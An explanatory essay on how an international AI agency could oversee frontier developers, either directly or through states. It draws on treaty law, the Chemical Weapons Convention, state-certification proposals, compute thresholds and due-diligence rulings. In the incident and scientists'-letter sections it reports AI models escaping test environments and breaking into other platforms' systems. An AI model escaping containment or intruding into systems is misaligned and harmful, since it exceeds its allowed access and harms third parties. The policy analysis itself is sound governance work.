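# Should an international AI agency regulate companies directly or only states?

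## Background: whom an international agency binds and who builds frontier AI

An international AI agency would let countries jointly oversee the most capable AI systems. No such agency exists. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed one in 2023, and in September 2026 the leaders of some twenty countries asked United Nations members to explore creating one.

An international agency is usually a standing organization that states create by treaty, with its own staff and defined powers. Its members are states, and its rules normally bind states. The most capable AI systems come mostly from a handful of companies, so the designers of an AI agency must decide whether it will deal with those companies directly or only with the governments that have authority over them. If it deals only with governments, it depends on each government's laws and its willingness to apply them to companies it may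 be proud of. Dealing with companies directly requires governments to agree beforehand, including the few governments in whose countries those companies are based.

### Treaties, states and companies

A treaty is a written agreement, binding under international law, between states or between states and international organizations. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the basic rules. A state that has joined a treaty must carry it out in good faith and cannot use its national law as an excuse for failing to. A state that has not joined owes nothing under it unless it consents. Consent is needed because no legislature stands above states with the power to bind them, as a parliament can bind citizens who voted for the losing side. The exceptions are narrow. For example, the UN Security Council can issue orders that every UN member must obey, but every member accepted that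 power on joining, and the United States and China can each veto such an order.

Companies are a step further removed, since they cannot ordinarily join a treaty, and signing an agreement with a government does not change that. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, considered such an agreement in 1952, after Iran had nationalized its oil industry. Britain, suing on behalf of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, argued that the company's 1933 concession from Iran was a treaty as well as a contract. The court ruled that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation, to which Britain was not a party.

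International legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law in one's own name. States have it in full, and international organizations have as much of it as their purposes require. The International Court of Justice settled the point about organizations in 1949, after assassins in Jerusalem killed the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte in 1948 and the UN asked whether it could itself claim compensation from the state responsible. The court said it could, but added that this did not make the UN a state. An AI agency with legal personality could likewise sign an inspection agreement with a government and bring a claim if the government broke it. Companies have very limited personality. Many investment treaties let a foreign company take a government to arbitration, but treaties rarely put duties on companies. States have nevertheless given international bodies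 power over companies in a few fields, including seabed mining.

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make rules, judge cases and enforce the results. A state may regulate its own companies wherever they operate, and sometimes foreign companies whose conduct has effects at home. But it can mostly enforce its rules only within its own borders, because officials may not use public power on another state's territory without that state's permission. A French or UN inspector therefore needs the consent of the United States to carry out a compulsory inspection of a data centre in Texas.

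Even voluntary cooperation can depend on a company's home state, the state whose law and authority it mainly falls under. In October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block that had stopped American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, early access to their models, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

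For these reasons, a treaty usually binds a company indirectly. The treaty obliges the state, and the state passes a law that obliges the company. A duty of this kind is a state-mediated obligation.

### Who builds frontier models

A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. No official register of them exists, but the lists of companies that sign safety pledges give a fair idea of how few there are. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. All six have their headquarters in the United States, and Nvidia is better known for selling chips than for training models. Two months later nine companies and nine governments signed a declaration in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the companies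 as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The two lists include thirteen companies in total, since Anthropic and OpenAI appear on both. Eight are American, and the other five are from Germany, Canada, Italy, France and Britain. Not all thirteen are frontier developers in a strict sense. Black Forest Labs makes image models, Synthesia makes video software, and the American company Hugging Face is mainly a platform where others share models. The American leaders' nearest competitors are Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, but no Chinese company signed either text.

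The United States and China have home-state authority over nearly every frontier developer, so a treaty between those two alone would cover most of the field. If 190 states joined a treaty without them, its members would have home-state authority over almost none of the leading developers and would have to rely on other means of influence, such as control over access to their markets. The small number of developers also makes direct oversight more practical than it would be in banking, for example, because an agency that inspected every frontier developer in the world would have perhaps a dozen firms to visit.

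### Five powers over a company

"Regulating companies directly" can refer to any of five powers: writing rules for companies, receiving their reports, inspecting them, punishing them and giving them a seat in the agency. An agency could hold some powers without the others, and it could exercise each one directly or through a state.

| Power | Through a state | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | The agency adopts a standard and each member state writes it into national law | The agency's rule binds the developer as soon as the agency adopts it |
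| Receiving reports | The developer reports to a national authority, which informs the agency | The developer reports to the agency |
| Inspecting | The state inspects, or admits the agency's inspectors case by case | The agency's inspectors enter under a standing power |
| Punishing | The agency faults the state, and the state fines the developer or withdraws its licence | The agency itself fines, suspends or excludes the developer |
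| Giving a seat | Company staff attend as part of a national delegation | The company attends in its own name, with a vote or as an observer |

Direct regulation, then, means that an international body itself sets duties for a company, or inspects or punishes it, without needing a national decision each time. States still have to agree to create any such power first. Unlike the other four items on the list, the seat gives the company influence over the agency. It is included because companies may ask for a seat in return for accepting the other four.

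A real incident shows how much the reporting route can matter. Riehl (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other platforms. If an international agency had existed and companies reported to it through states, OpenAI would have told an American authority, which would have chosen what to pass on and when, perhaps holding back details it considered sensitive. Under direct reporting, the agency would have had OpenAI's own account, possibly on the same day, but could not have checked it without the power to inspect.

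### Three positions

One view is that the agency should deal only with states. Under this arrangement, known as jurisdictional certification, it would check whether each country regulates its AI industry well enough and certify those that do. Companies would still answer to their own governments. A group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed something similar in a 2024 statement, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces. They wanted an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together and play a part in the "eventual auditing of AI safety regulations across different jurisdictions". Such a body would audit the regulations without dealing directly with developers. Governments should find this easier to accept than foreign inspectors. The weakness is that a country can have an excellent law but enforce it leniently against its most valuable company.

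Others want the agency to inspect developers itself. The best-known version of this proposal came from a developer, OpenAI, whose co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published the blog post *Governance of superintelligence* on 22 May 2023, as Quartz reported at the time. The post took the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks that nuclear material stays out of weapons, as the pattern for governing AI more intelligent than people. Under the proposal, any effort above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the specialized chips and data centres used to train and run AI models), would need to answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely a developer deployed a model, and set how tightly the developer had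 to secure it. Companies would begin voluntarily, and individual countries would follow with rules of their own.

Of the five powers, OpenAI's proposed authority would have the power to inspect and something close to the power to punish, since it could limit deployment. The founders compared it to the IAEA, whose inspectors enter nuclear plants under agreements with the states concerned. An exact copy would therefore work through governments, but the founders wrote as if the authority would deal with each "effort" directly. They did not say which they meant, and they may not have needed to in 2023.

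Another proposal is to make the companies members of the agency, or at least give them a recognized role in it, on the grounds that they know the technology and control the systems. The worry is that the agency would be too lenient with companies that take part in it.

### The Call and the scientists' letter

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal to governments and industry, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They call on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organizations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can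 use trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

Counts of the signatories differ, partly because the Call remains open for endorsement. The Finnish president's office, in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gave 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, including two Finns and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The launch list includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China or France. Stanciuc also named France among the absentees. In November France signed the Paris declaration,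 which cites the Call with approval and which the press has nicknamed the "Paris Call", but signing the declaration does not add a country to the Call.

The leaders say almost nothing about who would be bound. They want testing to be mandatory, but they address the request to companies, which cannot make it mandatory for their competitors. A government or agency would have to do that, and the leaders name neither. Their institution would "enable" verification, which could mean sending inspectors into laboratories or publishing methods for national inspectors to use. It would convene states when capabilities cross a threshold, but the leaders do not mention the developer whose model crossed it. The only one of the five powers they clearly give the institution is a share in writing rules, and they do not say whether those rules would bind anyone.

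*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), published in October, addresses a narrower concern. Several organizations had disclosed that their models had broken out of poorly sealed test environments and into other people's systems. The letter has 420 signatories, from 34 countries by Reuters' count, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It recommends that organizations working with models capable of cyberattacks adopt strong containment immediately and keep such models off the internet by default. It also calls for an international body to standardize good practice for models that need a connection and to keep a record of containment failures. Organizations would have to report security incidents of this kind to the body, which would eventually make them public.

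Press coverage described this body as more powerful than the scientists had proposed. Reuters' headline described it as enforcing standards, and Riehl's as a regulator. The letter gives the body two of the five powers, writing standards and receiving reports, and includes no inspectors or penalties. The reporting duty looks direct, since incidents "must be reported to the body", but the scientists do not say what would oblige a company to report. A treaty, national laws or a condition in contracts could do so. Nor do they say who would set the body up, though they want governments and experts consulted. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has gone further. Riehl reports that he suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models. That sounds much more like direct regulation, though such a board could also work through national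 law.

Not everyone accepts that a new body is necessary. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. The signatories partly agree. They write that the breakouts can be seen as lapses in ordinary cybersecurity, and they want better engineering and more alignment research. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI. That may be true for companies that sell in Europe, but the Act less clearly addresses a breakout during testing in California, before the developer has put the model on sale anywhere.

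Both companies and governments signed the Paris declaration of 9 November. The developers among them promised to disclose the capabilities and known risks of their models and to build in ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also promised to meet safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognize, so the arrangement relies on states. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new international mechanism on incidents would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Legally, that is right, because the declaration is a political statement with no penalties attached. The list of signatories is still unusual, because it includes Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI but not the United States government, which has more legal authority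 over those three companies than all nine signatory governments together.

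## How treaty duties reach companies through national law

When a treaty binds only states, its duties reach companies in several steps. The state first passes an implementing law, which turns its treaty duties into duties for people and companies. A national authority then licenses companies or collects their reports, officials and courts punish those who break the law, and an international body checks on the state. If any step fails, a company can keep doing what its government has promised to prevent.

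The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a good test of the method because it governs a large private industry whose products are mostly harmless.

### From the treaty to an American chemical company

The convention forbids its 193 member states to make, hold or use chemical weapons. Article VII requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids to states, to back the ban with criminal penalties, and to apply those penalties to its own citizens abroad. Each state must also set up a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the agency in The Hague that oversees the convention, and tell the OPCW which laws it has passed. Article VI requires each state to ensure that toxic chemicals serve only permitted purposes. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide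 for governments, explains that a state must therefore regulate and oversee its chemical industry as well as ban weapons.

The convention sorts the chemicals that matter most into three lists, called schedules. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes Schedule 1 as the most tightly controlled, since it covers nerve and blister agents with very few peaceful uses. Industry often makes chemicals on the other two lists in large quantities. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes, but it is on Schedule 2 because it can be turned into mustard gas in one step.

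An American company that makes more than a tonne of thiodiglycol in a year must report it to the Commerce Department. That duty comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 and the regulations under it, so the company can comply without reading the treaty. The Commerce Department passes the figures to the State Department, the national authority, which sends the country's declaration to the OPCW. The OPCW reminded members this April, in *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), that the convention puts the duty to declare on "[e]ach State Party". OPCW inspectors may then visit the plant, with American officials present.

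If the company fails to report, the OPCW has no claim against it, but American officials can fine it. The 1998 act capped fines at $5,000 for failing to report or keep records and $25,000 for refusing an inspection, and allowed up to a year in prison for knowing violations. If American officials did nothing, the OPCW's members could only act against the United States, by asking it to correct the failure, suspending its rights as a member or taking a grave case to the UN Security Council. They suspended Syria's vote in 2021 after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. Fines on the American scale would be trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on data centres, so an AI law would need penalties tied to revenue, or a power to stop a training run.

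The United States was also slow. It ratified the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, and the Commerce Department did not issue its regulations until the end of 1999. The OPCW spent three years inspecting commercial plants in other countries before it could inspect one in the United States. The act also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, an exception that the convention does not contain. Congress would have at least as much reason to add such an exception to an AI law.

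### Bond v. United States

A court can also narrow an implementing law, as the US Supreme Court did with the 1998 act in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that a close friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She took an arsenic compound from the chemical company where she worked, bought a second chemical online, and over several months spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and door handle. The friend burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

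The act's wording supported the prosecutors. Congress had closely followed the convention's definition, so the act covered any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, unless the purpose is peaceful. All nine justices nevertheless voted to overturn the conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, called the crime "an amateur attempt by a jilted wife to injure her husband's lover", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says*. He reasoned that American states normally deal with local crime, and that Congress had not clearly said it meant to take over cases like this one.

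The ruling was about what Congress intended. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*, a briefing for members of Congress, stresses that the majority did not decide the limits of Congress's constitutional power to carry out treaties. The other three justices would have held that the treaty power did not allow the federal government to punish Bond.

That constitutional doubt matters less for AI than it may seem. Training and selling a frontier model is large-scale interstate business, which Congress can regulate under its commerce power with or without a treaty. The Court did not consider that power in Bond's case. The drafting problem is more serious. Treaty language is often broad because many governments had to agree on it, and if a legislature copies it into national law, judges may interpret it narrowly. An American law to carry out an AI treaty would have to specify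 which developers, models and activities it covers, and developers' lawyers would challenge those definitions.

### How many states have complete laws

According to the latest count, in the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 130 of the 193 member states (67%) had laws containing all of the "initial measures" on 31 July 2025. These measures are the minimum for a country with no chemical plants to declare, and include definitions, controls on the listed chemicals, prohibitions and penalties. Another 36 states had some of the measures, and 27 had reported no implementing law. In 2013, 107 states had all of them, so 23 more completed their laws in twelve years, two of them in the last year. Every member except Somalia had named a national authority, presumably because designating an office is much easier than passing a law.

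The figures come from governments' own reports. Some governments gave less complete answers than they had before, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping. The figures also cover only whether laws exist, so the 130 would include a state with a complete statute but no prosecutors who understand chemistry.

Most of the states without an implementing law seem to lack the capacity to pass one. Of these 27 states, 25 had told the OPCW that they had a draft. Some drafts have been stuck for years, and governments complain of too few staff and high turnover. The other two states, Eritrea and Papua New Guinea, have little chemical industry. Such gaps still matter for chemical weapons, because a trafficker can look for a country where the trade is not a crime. For frontier AI, the number of states with laws would be much less informative, because the laws of the United States and China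 would matter more than all the others combined.

National laws were slow to catch up when the convention's rules changed, which is more worrying for AI. In November 2019 the members agreed to add new chemicals to Schedule 1, including the Novichok family of nerve agents, one of which Russian agents had used in the English city of Salisbury the year before. The change bound every member from 7 June 2020. Five years later the OPCW knew of only 82 states, or 43%, whose national law covered the new chemicals. The western group had done best, with 21 of its 29 members, compared with 13 of 52 in Africa. Some of the remaining 99 may have acted without telling the OPCW. Part of the difference comes from how the laws are drafted. If a national law refers directly to the convention's list, a change to the list can take effect at home without a new vote, but a country that copied the list into its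 statute has to amend the statute.

### Resolution 1540 and the Council of Europe convention

Governments have tried both a stricter and a looser way of obliging states to pass laws. The UN Security Council took the stricter way in April 2004, when it adopted Resolution 1540. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had recently been exposed for selling nuclear technology through private firms in several countries. The resolution requires every UN member, without any need for ratification, to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that stop non-state actors, including companies, from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members must also control related materials and exports.

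Even so, the resolution reaches a company only through national law. A committee of the Council collects reports from governments and helps them fill gaps in their laws. More than 180 states have reported at least once, but the committee cannot punish a state for a poor law, and the resolution does not define "appropriate" or "effective". A similar resolution on AI could put every state under a duty on the same day, which no treaty can do, but any of the five permanent members could veto it. They gave up little in 2004, because they were restricting weapons that they already had and did not want others to get. With a resolution on AI, the United States and China would be placing duties on their own leading companies.

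The looser model is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the first binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 countries, separate from the EU, and it let other states negotiate and sign. All parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, Article 3 requires each party only to "address risks and impacts". A party can either apply the convention's main principles and obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the treaty's treatment of private actors to the circumstances in which governments negotiated it. The United States, which took part as an observer, had pressed to leave private companies out of the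 core obligations.

The convention is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so four more parties must ratify, including three member states such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or Britain.

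Three parties have made declarations about companies, and they differ:

- Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors, without further conditions.
- The EU will apply them through its AI Act to companies that place AI systems on the European market, make them available or use them there.
- Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" and has not said what they are.

The United States has made no declaration and need not make one until it ratifies. If it did ratify, it could choose the same option as Ukraine and argue that voluntary commitments by its developers were appropriate. The convention also leaves out activities related to national security, as the European Commission (2025) noted when it proposed that the EU join. This flexibility makes it easier for governments to sign, but a developer cannot tell from the treaty what it will have to do.

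### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest design for applying the national-law method to AI. It proposes that an International AI Organization (IAIO) set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions that meet them. The proposal is modeled on bodies that audit how well governments supervise airlines and shipping and enforce money-laundering rules on banks. Two of the twelve authors, Owen Larter and Simon Staffell, worked at Microsoft, which under this design would answer to an American regulator and receive no international inspectors. The report states that it does not necessarily represent the views of the authors' employers, and its arguments should be judged on their merits.

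To earn a certificate, a country would need suitable laws and the capacity to enforce them. In one proposed version, its national regulator would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train any large models, and getting it would depend on the developer's security and compliance record. It would need another for each frontier model, and would have to describe the training method, data and hardware to the regulator before training began. Data centres above a certain size would need the third kind. They would have to account for their chips, report customers who train frontier models, and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

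*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, describes an agency that would certify countries but have no power to fine anyone. Its certificates would matter because member states would make trade depend on them, an arrangement the paper calls conditional market access. Members would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialized chips and other inputs to those countries. The paper suggests that the scheme might begin with "just a few major players" whose trade rules would then draw in the rest.

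The agency could require each country to write these trade bans into its own law as a condition of certification. Usually, when a state breaks an agreement, other governments have to find the political will to punish it, and each would rather leave that to someone else. With the bans already in law, punishment would happen unless governments acted to stop it. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, it could start a wave of withdrawals.

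The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer can stop an uncertified aircraft, but AI can reach a country as a download, or as advice that an engineer used in designing a car. The paper acknowledges that software is difficult to control and predicts that export control systems would have to develop further. The chip ban is more practical because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. It would most affect countries that have to import them. The United States is less vulnerable because American firms design most of the leading chips, although it still depends on factories in Taiwan and on Dutch chipmaking machines.

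### A training run under the proposed thresholds

In the proposal's examples, the model licence applies above 10^24 operations (the individual arithmetic steps in training) and the data centre licence above 1,000 chips. The two thresholds are reasonably consistent. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip when the proposal appeared, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice, so a thousand of them would reach 10^24 in about 29 days.

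Suppose a developer in a certified country plans a run of 10^26 operations on 20,000 such chips, which would take about 145 days. The run is 100 times the first threshold and the data centre is 20 times the second, so all three licences apply. The developer files its plans, and it or an outside tester assesses the risks. The regulator checks that the run takes place on the hardware listed in the application. If the data centre also rents chips to an unlicensed firm, the regulator should fine the data centre or withdraw its licence. If the regulator does not act, the agency may find out at its next assessment and withdraw the country's certificate. Other members would then stop buying the country's AI products and stop selling it chips.

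The last step would also hurt the country's law-abiding AI companies. This could be useful, because they would press their government to deal with the offender. But the penalty would be so heavy that the agency would hesitate to use it for anything less than a scandal, so it would also need intermediate measures, such as a public warning or a deadline.

Training runs now far exceed the thresholds. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which was already 20 times the threshold when the proposal appeared. In 2024, Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations and as many as 16,000 chips to train the largest version of Llama 3.1. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 500 times the threshold. By then, xAI's data centre in Memphis had some 200,000 chips. Leading developers now seldom publish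 such figures, but they have kept building larger data centres, so the best models of 2026 probably exceed the threshold by even more.

A run of 10^24 operations is now cheap. At two dollars an hour for each chip, the 29-day run above costs about $1.4 million, which many start-ups and some universities could afford. A regulator that kept the threshold would have to license many organizations that are nowhere near the frontier. If it raised the threshold, a model below the new line might be as dangerous as one that needed a licence in 2023, because better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from fewer operations. Trager and colleagues expected the number to need regular adjustment, but did not say how a regulator should weigh these two problems.

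*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, also relies on national licences but sets different thresholds. These are 10^25 operations for training and, for data centres, 10^17 operations a second, which about a hundred H100 chips reach at full speed. A data centre of that size would need three years to complete a run of 10^25 operations, so the rule would cover many sites that could not train a licensable model in any reasonable time. This may be deliberate, since a developer could otherwise split a run among several small sites.

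### Does keeping inspectors out protect secrets?

The main argument for certifying states is that it protects developers' secrets. To judge whether a frontier model is safe, an inspector may need to see how the developer built it, including its algorithms and data methods. International staff come from many countries, and some might take what they learn to a rival company or government. Trager and colleagues point out that states are believed to have used the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, to learn technical secrets. If only American officials examine American developers, international staff don't see this information and can't pass it on.

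The argument is sound, but the agency would still need sensitive knowledge for other parts of its work. The paper concedes that the agency could not always write good standards without understanding frontier AI. To set a threshold in computing operations, for example, the agency has to know how efficient the best algorithms are. According to the paper, a regulator can estimate efficiency from a model's training compute and test scores without seeing the algorithm. The paper also suggests borrowing the IAEA's precautions for handling intelligence from governments, such as private briefings for the director and a few trusted staff, or letting a state recommend a standard without giving the technical reasons. The paper expects that states would still withhold some information that the public interest requires.

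Certification raises a harder problem, which the report treats more lightly. The agency is supposed to judge whether a national regulator enforces its rules well. If the American regulator had approved a model after testing whether it could help make a biological weapon, the agency would need the results to judge whether the tests were any good, and those results would be among the most sensitive documents in the field. Without them, it could confirm only that the regulator had a budget, a staff and a written procedure. That might satisfy Canada or Japan, which trust American officials to some degree, but China and the United States would have little reason to accept certificates for each other's regulators on that basis.

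The strength of the secrecy argument also depends on what inspectors would see. Stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would let a rival run the system, and details of training methods would help it catch up. A count of chips, a log of safety incidents or proof that a test took place would reveal much less. Secrecy is therefore a strong reason not to give foreign staff the weights and training code, but a weak reason to stop them from checking the rest. Developers already have to guard against other threats, such as hackers and employees who leave for competitors, and a national regulator that collected several companies' secrets would itself be an attractive target.

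### Monitoring companies at their government's request

The proposal makes one exception to the rule that the agency deals only with states. A country without the experts to supervise a developer could ask the agency to do it. The agency's staff would then monitor the company directly, but the country would keep the power to punish it. In terms of the five powers, the agency would inspect and probably receive reports, only for as long as the government wished.

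Trager and colleagues present this as a service that would save a small country the cost of building a technical regulator and protecting the data it collected. The country could also enter the certified market sooner. Outside inspection is also more believable. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his agency's work to lift inspection and observed that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift might be less credible.

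Blix's remark applies equally to the United States inspecting American companies, which the design otherwise relies on. Under the exception, international staff would know most about developers in countries with weak regulators and least about those that build the most powerful models. The paper mentions a partial remedy, in which members could make access to chips and markets depend on accepting company-level monitoring. It warns that this would be controversial, and that a certificate would lose some of its value if a country needed monitoring as well. Company-level monitoring would also give up much of the secrecy that justified certifying states.

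### Weak regulators, slow laws and powerful members

Few national regulators are ready for the work that certification would give them. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August. Most were fairly well prepared in their institutions and organization, but weaker in technical evaluation and in verification and compliance. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The same was true of capacity to control how developers deploy risky models. Some countries may have capacity they do not publicize, so the real position could be somewhat better. Still, if the agency opened tomorrow with a demanding test, most of these countries would fail it, and with an easier test the agency would certify regulators that cannot evaluate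 a model. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led this assessment, is also an author of the IAIO proposal, which offers technical help to countries that fall short. Such help takes years, though, and the countries with leading developers would have to be ready first.

Legislation is also slow. The Novichok change only added a few entries to a list, yet most countries had not confirmed it after five years. A new generation of AI models arrives within months. Legislatures could save time by passing a broad law once and leaving the details to a regulator, which could follow the agency's standards as they changed. This works better in some countries than in others. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington held that later decisions by the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, were not binding law in the United States, partly because it doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking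 to an international body. An American regulator could still adopt each new standard through its own procedure, but that takes time, and companies can challenge the result in court.

The hardest objection to answer is that the agency would depend on powerful states that it must also judge. It would need money, experts and technical information from the United States and China, and would have to be willing to find that either falls short of its standards. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, to keep them involved, but this would give the countries with the most at stake a permanent say in how the agency judges them. The OPCW offers a discouraging precedent. In 2002 the United States, its largest contributor, accused its director-general, José Bustani, of mismanagement and persuaded the members to dismiss him. Bustani said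 the United States objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

Outside criticism can sometimes lead a powerful state to change its laws, but the change may not last. In 2016, assessors of money-laundering controls rated the United States non-compliant on revealing who really owns companies. Congress passed a disclosure law in 2021, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

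It might help if the agency published its assessments, barred a country from voting on its own certificate, and let a negative finding take effect unless nearly all members voted against it. The World Trade Organization used a rule like the last of these for trade disputes, and for two decades its rulings went against large and small members alike. The United States then blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 the appeals body has had too few to hear a case.

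## When a state answers for harm done by its AI companies

If national law fails to stop a company from harming people abroad, the injured country may have a claim against the company's home state. Such a claim does not always require an AI treaty, because general international law already obliges states, in at least some fields, to prevent serious harm to other countries. If that duty worked well for AI, governments would regulate their developers to avoid paying for the damage, and the case for an international agency would be weaker.

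### The company's act and the state's failure

Attribution is the set of legal rules that determine when an act counts as the act of a state. The acts of a ministry or an army count, but a private company's normally do not, even if the company has its headquarters in the country and broke the country's laws. The main exceptions are when a company exercises government powers, acts on a government's instructions, or does something that a government later adopts as its own act.

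A state can still be responsible for its own failure to control a company. An early example is the *Alabama*, a warship that a private shipyard near Liverpool built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. American diplomats warned the British government, but officials acted too late to stop the ship from sailing in July 1862. It went on to capture or destroy some 65 vessels. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold for this and similar failures. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, cites the award in its work on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable measures to prevent harm by private actors under its authority. The claim succeeded partly because an 1871 treaty between the two governments had set up the arbitration and spelled out the duty.

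In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941 arbitrators held Canada responsible and set limits on the smelter's emissions. They stated what lawyers now call the no-harm rule: a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury in another state. They also required "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

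### The due-diligence test

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania had not warned the ships about mines it must have known were there, given how closely it watched that coast. The court said that Albania's control of the territory did not prove it knew about the mines, but that Britain could rely on indirect evidence because it could not freely collect direct evidence in Albania.

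A warning would have been enough in the Corfu Channel, but industry needs continuous oversight, as the International Court of Justice explained in 2010 in *Pulp Mills*. Uruguay had let a Finnish company, Botnia, build a mill on the river that Uruguay shares with Argentina. The court held that due diligence required a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance against private operators, and ensure that the environmental effects were studied before work began. It found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and consult Argentina in time, but that Argentina had not proved that the mill was causing unlawful pollution. The court considered its finding of a breach a sufficient remedy, and the mill stayed open.

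The fullest statement of the test is the court's advisory opinion on climate change of July 2025, which the United Nations General Assembly had requested. Due diligence is a duty of conduct, so a state that did everything it reasonably could is not responsible merely because harm occurred. Four matters decide whether it did enough:

- **Knowledge.** There must be a risk of significant harm that the state knew about or should have known about. A state has to look for scientific information and may not ignore plausible signs of danger because the science is uncertain.
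- **Capacity.** A rich state with expert regulators must do more than a poor one.
- **Measures.** The state needs laws, monitoring and enforcement that cover private as well as public operators. International standards help to show what is reasonable, even if they are not binding.
- **Danger.** The more likely and serious the harm, the more the state must do.

In its climate opinion, the court explains that the wrongful act is a state's failure to regulate private companies' greenhouse gas emissions, so nobody has to attribute those emissions to the state. Some governments had argued that they could not be responsible for the emissions, but the court replied that this misunderstood the claim. The court's reasoning would also apply to an AI developer if a due-diligence duty covers AI.

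The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change gives governments little detail about how to regulate companies. *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Van Asselt, 2025) contrasts it with an opinion the Inter-American Court of Human Rights issued three weeks earlier. That court listed specific duties, including passing laws that make companies investigate their own effects on the climate.

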